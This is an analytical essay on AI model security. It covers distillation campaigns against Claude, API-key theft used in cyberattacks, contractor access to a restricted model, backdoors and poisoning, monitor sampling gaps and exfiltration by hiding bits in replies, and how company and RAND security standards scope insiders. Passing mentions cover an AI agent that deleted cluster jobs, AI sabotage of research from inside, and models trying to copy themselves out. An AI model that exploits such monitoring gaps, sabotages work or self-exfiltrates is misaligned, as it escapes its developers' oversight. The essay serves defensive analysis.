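DeepSeek had already contested the allegation about R1. Javaheri and colleagues count its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 as a rebuttal. The paper's best evidence is a version of the model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to start from. This shows that R1 didn't need OpenAI's reasoning, although DeepSeek could still have used some. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign against distillation as partly political, intended to align Congress, the executive branch and industry behind one agenda.

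### How much distillation contributed

Independent analysts disagree about how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models. It cites Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, some of which develop ways to distill models without being detected. Much of that work comes from researchers linked to the military, the defense industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The papers are good evidence of interest and skill, but they don't measure how much commercial models such as Qwen or Kimi gained from distillation.

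Interconnects took the opposite view in response to the February account, arguing that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. It estimated hundreds of billions of tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, which could meaningfully help the later stages of training, but it didn't consider distillation crucial even there. Outputs from a stronger model sometimes make a student model worse, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

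Part of that argument is now out of date. In July 2026 Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks as it had reported in February. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* is also partly out of date. It argued that independent laboratories distill because they lack data, while laboratories inside large technology companies need distillation less because they can use data from the rest of the business. It noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the large companies, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it has measured.

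*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes an argument that doesn't depend on these counts. It argues that the biggest leaps in capability come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and that another model's text mostly helps it get started. A company that lost access to Claude could start more slowly, or pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do. The results of Javaheri and colleagues fit this view, since reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, but the experiments used small models solving mathematics problems.

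But the same essay says that reinforcement learning is limited by factors such as the variety and reliability of the training environments, the sets of tasks and automatic checks on which a model practices. It treats these environments as something each company builds for itself. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its environments, and DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Neither use requires training on the text of Claude's replies, so an estimate of what distillation contributed would leave out part of what access to Claude contributed.

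The disagreement also depends on whether people mean lower cost or greater capability. The Zyphra researcher says companies prefer models to human experts because models are vastly cheaper and the quality is similar. If so, distillation saves a lot of money even where it adds little capability at equal cost. The agencies could then be right that distillation made Chinese models cheaper and faster to develop, even if they are wrong that it is the core of how the companies build them.

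### When a customer becomes an attacker

A distillation attack can consist entirely of questions that any customer might ask. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

The easiest test is to count any breach of the terms of use as an attack, but it covers too much. Interconnects notes that providers have long banned using their outputs to build competing models. Academics used to worry about this rule, and no provider acted against the smaller developers who broke it. Suppose one of Larkspur's banks trains a small model to sort its own mail, using a few thousand of the chatbot's replies. If Larkspur's terms forbid training on those replies, the bank has broken its contract,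 but few people would call that an attack.

The use of false identities is stronger evidence. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got around this through resellers who used invented names and stolen cards and passwords. Such deception is fraud, whatever the buyers did with the replies. To meet Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation, a campaign must be covert, industrial in scale, unauthorized, and aimed at copying a model's capabilities.

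Scale alone is weak evidence of distillation. A busy bank could exceed Anthropic's threshold of 10,000 transcripts in a day of ordinary customer service. The bank differs from a distiller in its intent, but a provider usually has to guess at that intent from the pattern of requests.

It also matters whether the model's developer permitted the training. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model, and describes this as legal because Kimi is an open model. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download and use. Training on its outputs may have helped Moonshot as much as training on a closed model's outputs, but it is hard to see what Moonshot took without permission.

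Other cases involve an offense but not necessarily distillation. When Moonshot answered its customers with Claude's replies, it used Claude without authorization and misled those customers. If it had deleted every reply afterward, no student model would have learned from Claude, and Moonshot would have gained no capability.

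## Using or altering a model without taking its weights

Moonshot answered its own customers with Claude's replies, so it benefited from the model without having to copy or imitate it. Criminals get the same benefit by using stolen passwords, as do people who gain access through a contractor's systems. An attacker can also change a model's weights on the owner's server, or build a substitute model only to practice attacks on the real one. If an attack counts as successful only when the attacker obtains a copy of the weights, all of these attacks would be recorded as failures.

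The table compares them with possession of the weights.

| Attack | Can the owner end it? | Can the owner monitor it? | Can the attacker retrain the model? | Who pays to run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | No | No | Yes | The attacker |
| Using a stolen account or key | Yes, by canceling it | Yes, but the thief's requests are mixed with the customer's | Only if the account includes that service, and the owner keeps the result | The customer |
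| Using the model from inside | Yes, after finding the route | Only if the owner logs internal use | Possibly, with enough access | The owner or its contractor |
| Altering the weights | Yes, with a clean copy | Yes, by checking the file and the model's behavior | Yes, until the owner undoes the change | The owner |
| Rehearsing on a substitute | Only by changing the real model | Not during the rehearsal | Only the substitute | The attacker |

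Having the weights is better for the attacker on most of these points, but running the model costs the attacker more. At RAND's 2024 price of just under half a cent per thousand tokens, someone with stolen weights would pay up to $5,000 for a billion tokens. If the attacker uses a stolen key instead, the customer pays for the tokens and the attacker needs no special hardware.

### Stolen accounts and keys

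Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse lists three benefits of stealing a customer's API key: selling it, running attacks at the customer's expense, and hiding behind the customer's name. If anyone can buy access to the model, the thief gets no capability that a paying customer lacks.

Mixing stolen requests with a customer's also makes the theft hard to measure. Suppose one of Larkspur's banks sends 50,000 requests a day and a thief adds 500. Traffic rises by 1 percent, which looks like an ordinary busy day. Larkspur could count the thief's requests only after working out which ones the bank didn't send. It's often easier to find out how long the thief had the key, but that is a poor measure of the harm.

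Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and continue their attack on a nonprofit. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mostly against European political parties, media, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 organizations and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party donors and members.

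A provider can cancel a key in moments, but the attacker may have others. The hacktivist's software switched among several keys. Another criminal operation set up a fake discount AI service and persuaded visitors to install a program that stole their keys and login sessions. When victims reset their credentials, the program sent the criminals the new ones. An evaluator should therefore measure how long the attacker kept access by any route, which can be much longer than a single key remains valid.

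A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing keys for several providers, then targeted about 30 AI companies in four days. The stated goal went beyond free computing to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but every attempt to reach it failed. This counts as a success if the criterion is unauthorized use, but not if it is access to a restricted model. A count of breaches at Anthropic would not include the attack, because the stolen keys came from customers' systems.

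### Mythos Preview and use from inside

An outside group gained access to a restricted model in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The members reportedly hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that they had built simple websites, and Bloomberg's source said they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

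Anthropic later disclosed what was probably the same incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The month, model and contractor route match, although The Next Web doesn't connect the two accounts. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached Anthropic's core networks.

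Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes. Its ability to end unauthorized use was of little value during the roughly two weeks before the tip.

The two weeks also measure how long a group could use the model, not how much it did. The figure would be the same for a group that built a few websites as for one that worked on an attack day and night. The number of requests would distinguish them better, though an evaluator would also need to know what the requests were for and which safeguards were missing. Here, Mythos Preview was running without the classifiers, or automatic filters, that block help with biological weapons.

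Safeguards can matter even when the weights are the same. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, have identical weights, but Fable 5 has filters that block more requests. A Fable 5 customer who gained unauthorized access to Mythos 5 would get answers that Fable 5's filters would have blocked, but no new weights.

Authorized users can also use a model without safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters were off for all the contractors who rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording which exchanges they would have flagged.

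Anthropic used another Claude model to review the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately ask for dangerous help. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations in the review could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of the contractors. An evaluator looking for unauthorized use would have missed that person, because the contractor would have authorized them.

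Monitoring of internal use can also miss most activity. One of Anthropic's monitors checked only 0.2 percent of some internal API traffic. If it sampled requests independently, it would have had an 18 percent chance of checking at least one of an intruder's first 100 requests, and an 86 percent chance of checking at least one of the first 1,000. It would still have had to flag the request as suspicious. In another incident, an AI agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it, because it had no monitoring record of the agent's work. An intruder with the same access might have left just as little evidence.

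### Altering the weights

An intruder who changes a model can influence everyone who uses it. In the earlier example of Larkspur's chatbot, "blocked" scored 5, "charged" 3 and "lost" 1, which gave "charged" a probability of about 12 percent. If an intruder edits the last layer to raise the score for "charged" to 6, its probability rises to 73 percent. Many customers would then read that their card has been charged when Larkspur has blocked it. The number of changed weights is a poor measure of success, because a small edit can mislead customers in this way, while a large random one may only break the model.

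Larkspur would probably notice such a crude edit quickly. A backdoor is harder to find because it changes the model's behavior only when a trigger appears. An evaluator should therefore measure how often the trigger works and how much the model's ordinary answers change. If the trigger works 95 percent of the time and the chatbot still answers 80 percent of its usual test questions correctly, Larkspur's routine tests won't reveal the backdoor. The harm also depends on how many customers encounter the trigger before Larkspur finds it.

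Larkspur can check the weights by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, with the hash of the approved version. If the two don't match, Larkspur can restore the approved file. But an attacker may have altered the model before Larkspur approved it. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, count poisoning, or planting harmful examples in a model's training data, as an attack on the model. The attacker doesn't have to touch the weight file, and the hash will match because the approved version is already corrupt. Larkspur might then have to retrain the model on clean data.

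An attacker may corrupt the backups as well. The hacktivist who used stolen keys tampered with the backups of a hacked website, so restoring them would have let the attacker back in. The same could happen to a model if its owner keeps backups where an intruder can edit them.

No case of an intruder altering a leading developer's weights appears to be public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a low rating to the risk from misalignment deliberately built into a model. Security experts still treat sabotage as seriously as theft. The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked deterring states from "theft or sabotage" of critical AI assets first. They ranked hardware that protects weights, code and data while a model is running fourth. Such hardware would help prevent copying, but anyone with a valid key could still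 use the model.

### Attacks rehearsed on a substitute

A fraudster may train an imitation of Larkspur's fraud classifier only to find messages that fool the imitation, then send them to Larkspur. Wang and Luan list this use of extracted models among the ways one attack leads to another.

Success here depends on the transfer rate, or how many of the inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target.

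Suppose the fraudster alters 100 messages. Of these, 80 fool the substitute, and 60 of those 80 also fool Larkspur's classifier, a transfer rate of 75 percent. If the classifier would have missed 8 of the 60 even without the changes, the changes account for only 52. A much lower rate could still be enough for a fraudster who needs only one payment to go through.

A substitute model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful it is for fooling the original. In the DeepSteal experiments, bits leaked from memory made a substitute for one image classifier 16 percentage points more accurate. The share of altered images that the original misclassified rose by about 60 points, to nearly all of them. That share includes any altered images that didn't fool the substitute, so it isn't strictly a transfer rate. The attack was much less effective on traffic signs, so the rate for one classifier is also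 a poor guide to the rate for another.

Even if Larkspur closes the account that supplied the training data, the fraudster keeps the substitute and can test thousands of messages on it without sending any to Larkspur. Larkspur can retrain its classifier, which may stop the prepared messages from working. But the new version may have learned some of the same weaknesses, so Larkspur would have to measure the transfer rate again to find out.

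### Whether revocable access is a lesser harm

A company can completely withdraw a model that customers use through its servers. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers to comply with a U.S. government order to keep foreign nationals from using them. Meta could not withdraw LLaMA in this way after it leaked. A person who loses access to a hosted model can't keep querying it or retrain it to remove its safeguards. These are good reasons to consider unauthorized use less harmful than theft of the weights, although disabling a model to stop a few intruders also cuts off every customer.

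But a short period of use may be enough for a dangerous task. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes an authorized test that Anthropic ran with U.S. intelligence agencies. The official said that Mythos identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had gone further, saying that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official's more cautious account still supports the argument, because an attacker who has learned of a flaw still knows about it after losing the model. An outsider without the agencies' cooperation might need longer, but the forum group had about two weeks.

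Biological weapons may be different. When Anthropic reviewed the period without filters, it reasoned that meaningful help with one would take repeated conversations over weeks. If so, ending access after a day would prevent most of the harm, but ending it after two weeks might not.

The harm also depends on what else the attacker could have used. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They were urging it to lift its order, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Still, Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos models in the cyberattacks it described in September. The hacktivist used weaker models to break into 14 organizations, and canceling the keys couldn't recover the stolen records.

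Being able to revoke access therefore protects the owner best against uses that take a long time or depend on continued access, such as running a competing service. If a task takes an afternoon and leaves the attacker with a lasting result, two weeks of access can be as good as having the weights. Revoking access can stop such a task only if the owner detects the intruder before the task is finished.

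Stricter account controls may also push some attackers toward theft. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company expects customer checks and defenses against distillation to make stolen weights more attractive, because these measures make other ways of using a model without safeguards more expensive.

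## How the choice of criterion decides which risks are evaluated

In February 2026, Anthropic rated one of the risks from its models as very low, but it has since raised the rating to low. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found its original assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The contractors who rated models with the biological filters off used these platforms before and after February, but this could affect the rating only once Anthropic included the platforms in the assessment.

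In every security evaluation, the evaluator first chooses an asset to protect, a list of attackers and a test of success. Risks outside these choices get no score, and readers can easily mistake a missing score for a low risk.

Suppose Larkspur has five incidents in a year. A gang copies 60 percent of the weight file before losing access. A rival trains an imitation on the chatbot's replies. A contractor uses an internal version of the model for a month without permission. An intruder edits the weights. An engineer explains Larkspur's new training method to a friend who works for a competitor. An evaluator who counts only complete copies of the weights would record none of these incidents.

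Under the scope of RAND's 2024 study, the count rises to two, because the study covers the gang's and the rival's theft and mimicry of weights. It leaves out the intruder who edited the weights, because it excludes integrity, and the contractor, because it excludes API misuse. It also leaves out the engineer, who gave away an idea rather than weights. RAND had good reason to limit its study, because a ranking of defenses against every possible harm would be hard to use. But a company that adopts RAND's security levels as its only target leaves out the same risks.

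### How Anthropic's scope has changed

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which get stricter as models become more dangerous. It first applied ASL-3 to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the security half of the standard protects weights "from being illicitly obtained". The protected asset has stayed much the same since the company's first policy in 2023, but the list of attacks and attackers has changed.

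The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the policy's scope narrowed in October 2024, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to protect models at ASL-2, the level below ASL-3, against distillation and "scaled attacks". Anthropic explained that these models hadn't reached potentially harmful levels of capability, and that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. Dropping the commitment makes sense if the policy exists only to prevent catastrophes, since an imitation of a harmless model is presumably harmless too, but it would make less sense if the policy were meant to protect the company's investment. Anthropic still tracks distillation elsewhere. In September 2026 it listed distillation among seven areas of misuse of its service, alongside fraud and cyberattacks.

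The second change, in May 2025, widened ASL-3's exclusion of insiders. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. This made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it for a released model.

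Anthropic had a different main concern for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3. For chemical and biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards across many topics) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't affect the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

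The argument about weapons depends on how likely a jailbreak is. Suppose ten employees could steal the weights, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of doing so and posting them online. The chance of a leak is then about 1 percent a year. If the chance of a universal jailbreak is 50 percent a year, adding the insiders raises the total only from 50 to 50.5 percent, and Anthropic is right that they hardly matter. But if better filters cut the chance of a jailbreak to 1 percent, the insiders account for about half the remaining risk. Excluding insiders was reasonable in 2025 under the first assumption, but could become unreasonable as the company's other safeguards improve.

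The small number of employees capable of leaking the weights is weak reassurance by itself, because only one person has to post them for everyone else to get them, as happened with LLaMA. A leak is also harder to remedy than a jailbreak, because a company can repair its filters but can't recall a leaked file.

Anthropic planned defenses against these insiders despite excluding them. The plans for ASL-3 that Anthropic (2026) published in October 2024 and kept on its policy page included a program for detecting insider threats, approval by several people before anyone could reach the weights, and fake weight files to catch intruders. Anthropic also planned to have outside testers simulate insider attacks. Because of the exclusion, Anthropic can declare ASL-3 met without showing that these measures would stop a sophisticated employee.

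### Commitments and recommendations

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. The table summarizes the parts most relevant to security.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
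|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Keep individuals and small teams from using products or stolen weights to cause a catastrophe; take precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Extend this to well-resourced groups and to altered weights, with security roughly at SL4 |
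| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Run ambitious security research projects; log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including insiders | Extend this to teams backed by leading states, with security roughly at SL4; restrict staff up to and including the chief executive |

The recommendations are much broader than RAND's 2024 scope. They cover unauthorized changes to a model and employees' misuse of internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product. Anthropic's policy recommends SL4, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own because a careful company might fall behind careless ones. In its own plans, Anthropic promises to work toward unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers, but it sets no deadline for achieving this.

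One recommendation also seems inconsistent. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that stealing weights would not make any team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by "top-tier states". It suggests this would probably require security around SL4. But RAND reserves SL5 for stopping these states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority. Either SL4 is too low or the goal is too ambitious for it, although Anthropic does describe the level as approximate.

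The test of success has also changed. ASL-3 concerned whether anyone illicitly obtained the weights, while the recommendations concern whether people become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. If a company stole Claude and used it to sell a cheaper chatbot, the attack would be a complete success under the older test but might not count under the newer one. Partial leaks and imitations could count under the newer test, but only if they made a catastrophe more likely.

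Anthropic also writes that organizations bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This makes sense in a policy about catastrophes, because a thief who kept the same safeguards would add little danger. But a company could then satisfy the recommendation even if a rival in the same regime could easily steal its weights.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the EU Code of Practice

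Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels and recommends different ones for different dangers. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended roughly SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are also recommendations to the industry, and Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

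OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead has a single security standard for models with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It lists kinds of controls, such as access management, supply-chain security and outside audits, but doesn't tie them to a RAND level. An auditor can check whether OpenAI has these controls, but it's harder to judge whether they are good enough, because OpenAI doesn't commit to stopping a particular category of attacker.

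Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and the list must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. A draft from March 2025 made RAND's SL3 the minimum, but the final version lets companies set their own goal. Two signatories can therefore both comply even if only one of them prepares for foreign intelligence services.

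In other respects, the Code is broader than the companies' standards. It lists unauthorized access and unauthorized release alongside theft, so it would cover the Larkspur contractor who used an internal model for a month. Its measures against insiders also cover AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. But the Code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, apparently because stealing the weaker model would add little risk.

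| Standard | Asset | Attackers | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3, since May 2025 | Model weights | Mainly criminals and other non-state attackers | Excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders |
| Anthropic's recommendation for automated AI research, July 2026 | Weights, and the model's integrity | Anyone, including teams backed by leading states | Includes everyone up to the chief executive |
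| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Model weights | Depends on the danger, from SL2 to SL4 | Outside RAND's threat model at SL2, inside it from SL3 |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Models with High capability | No RAND category | Access controls, but no stated type of insider |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Model weights and the infrastructure that holds them | At least non-state outsiders, plus others the company expects | Included, along with models that try to escape |

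The choice of RAND level also determines whether a company prepares for distillation, because limits on queries per account begin at SL3. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for a weapons-capable model, and a developer that does only what SL2 requires wouldn't need those limits. Someone could then train an imitation of the model even though the developer had met SL2.

### Whether the people most helped by a model would steal it

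Google DeepMind recommends only SL2 for weapons, arguing that people with few resources could do great damage with stolen weights but are unlikely to be able to steal them. A capable state could steal the weights, but it presumably employs weapons experts already and would gain less from a model.

This argument works if the thief and the user are the same person. Suppose 1,000 small groups want to use a model to build a weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of stealing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1 percent. Suppose also that one criminal gang has a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights and, if it succeeds, a 20 percent chance of posting them online. The chance that the gang steals and posts the weights is 1 percent, ten times as high, and all 1,000 groups would then have the model at once.

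RAND doesn't expect SL2 to stop such a gang, or the insiders who might also make stolen weights public. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks fit the second route better than the first, because the people who later downloaded the files didn't need to know how to break into computers.

A defender of SL2 could reply that most thieves would not publish the weights. An intelligence service has strong reasons to hide a theft, and a gang might demand a ransom or sell the file to one buyer. If the gang in the example had a 1 percent chance of posting the weights instead of 20 percent, its route would have a 0.05 percent chance of success, which is lower than the risk of direct theft. The case for SL2 depends on how often thieves publish what they steal, and two leaks of less dangerous models are too few to estimate that rate.

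The thief may also have no interest in weapons. A model good enough at biology to be dangerous is probably also good at writing software and answering customers' questions. A criminal might steal it for those abilities and then sell it to someone who wants help with a pathogen. The chance of theft depends on everything the model can do, so an evaluator who considers only would-be weapon makers will underestimate that chance.

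Setting different security levels for different dangers matters less because a model has only one set of weights. If a model can both help with weapons and automate AI research, its developer has to protect all of them at the higher level. SL2 applies only to a model that has reached the weapons threshold but not the AI research threshold.

Much of the difference between Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 for new kinds of weapons and Google DeepMind's SL2 comes from their different thresholds. Google DeepMind's level is for models that help people with limited or moderate resources. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its threshold for known weapons, where its recommendation mentions only precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic recommends SL4 for models that would help a team with millions of dollars and trained scientists. Such a team has a better chance of stealing the model or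 paying someone else to steal it, so the higher level follows from the same comparison of means and motive.

### The reported security levels of OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, as saying the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

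Accounts of the story are less clear about who carried out the reviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards. But Faisal reports that Anthropic disputed descriptions of the assessments and said RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

If Anthropic's objection is right, the rating could be wrong in either direction. Outside reviewers might not know about defenses that a company keeps secret, which would make the rating too low. They also couldn't find a forgotten copy of the weights or an employee with more access than the company intended, which would make it too high. The objection is a good reason to treat the rating as approximate, but it isn't evidence that the company is safer than reported.

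The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters because RAND expects a system at SL3 to stop gangs and ordinary insiders, but makes no such claim for a system below that level. Several accounts concluded that both companies could keep out criminals but not states. Mehta (2026), for example, wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that existing safeguards might work against cybercriminals and other non-state attackers. But if Rosen is right, the companies may also be vulnerable to some criminals.

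How vulnerable a company below SL3 is depends on which SL3 measures it lacks. A company could be below SL3 because it lacks one important measure or because it lacks most of them. RAND's lists aren't a compliance standard, so whether a company is "just below" SL3 is a matter of judgment.

The rating also has a narrow scope. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains that the main concern is theft of the models themselves, rather than users' conversations or personal details. EconoTimes notes that the level applies to companies, not to particular models. A single rating therefore wouldn't show whether a company protected its newest model much better than its older ones.

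According to Faisal, Anthropic had already described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards in its August risk report. The company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop them, and that it was investing heavily to change this. Anthropic can meet ASL-3 and still be highly vulnerable to China, because ASL-3 doesn't require it to stop China's best hackers. The reviewers used a scale that includes those hackers, so their rating reflected the vulnerability.

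Moving up the scale would be expensive. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow their research. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". When a company pays for these measures alone, much of the benefit goes to other people. That is a good argument for a legal requirement, but the law would have to specify which attackers a company must stop, which the final EU Code does only in part.

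### When the asset is an idea

Even if a company protects its weights at SL5, attackers could still steal the knowledge it used to make them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND published a separate framework for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. It lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories, compared with 38 vectors for weights. Its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five categories of attacker as the security levels for weights.

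Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include three kinds of insight among the things to protect. Some improve a model's original training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after that training, often cheaply. The rest make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable when it runs. The last group includes distillation, as a way to cut costs. RAND's 2024 study listed distillation as a way to attack a model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat a company's method of distilling its own models as something to protect.

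The new framework defines the harm as "loss of confidentiality", which can happen through theft, leakage or unauthorized replication. By this definition, an attack succeeds when someone gets an insight they shouldn't have, even if they never use it and no file leaves the company. An employee who accidentally reveals a technique at a party causes the same kind of loss as a spy who steals the code. If a competitor discovers the technique independently, the company loses its advantage but not confidentiality.

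This definition can reverse the result of a security test. Suppose Larkspur's chatbot has 10 billion weights, which take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Larkspur lets no more than 1 gigabyte a day leave its network, so copying the weights out takes at least 20 days. A 300-word description of Larkspur's new training method takes up about 2 kilobytes, or 1/500,000 of the daily limit. Larkspur would pass a test of whether it can prevent a quick theft of its weights, but fail a similar test for the training method.

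Even the much stricter checks that Rinberg and colleagues tested wouldn't help much. An attacker who could hide 40 bits in each reply would need 4 billion replies to send the 20-gigabyte file, but only 400 to send the description. An engineer could also memorize the method and leave without sending anything.

Insights lack what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a natural "size defense". They found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code would be harder to steal, but it isn't necessarily worth more.

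Insights also exist in more places than weights do. The same training recipe may be in a program, an internal document and the memories of the people who wrote it. A thief can copy the program, photograph the document or talk to one of those people. Locking down the program would stop only the first of these thefts, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't assign particular defenses to particular types of insight.

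The choice of criterion also changes which attackers are most dangerous. The 20 experts RAND consulted for the framework considered human intelligence gathering, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, highly feasible routes for every category of attacker, including amateurs. An amateur who befriends an engineer may need nothing more to learn an insight, but to steal weights they would still have to get a huge file out of the company.

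RAND's main defense is therefore compartmentalization, dividing information so that few people know a complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly require ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and a program to detect insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, companies might need isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures interfere with research more than securing weights does, because researchers need to discuss ideas to do their work.

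Weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting the weights as a foundation for protecting insights. But they accept that a company might aim for level 4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Reporting a single security level for such a company would be misleading.

### Which theft is worse

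In some cases, insights matter more than weights. Weights give a thief one working model, while a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who got a year's worth of improvements at once could match the same performance with about 65 percent less computing power, and two years' worth would reduce it by almost 90 percent.

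But these savings are useful only to someone who trains large models. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to make it more helpful. A thief who had learned of it before its publication would have gained no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained. A small criminal group with no data center could do little with the method except sell it, but could use stolen weights as soon as it rented enough computing power to run them.

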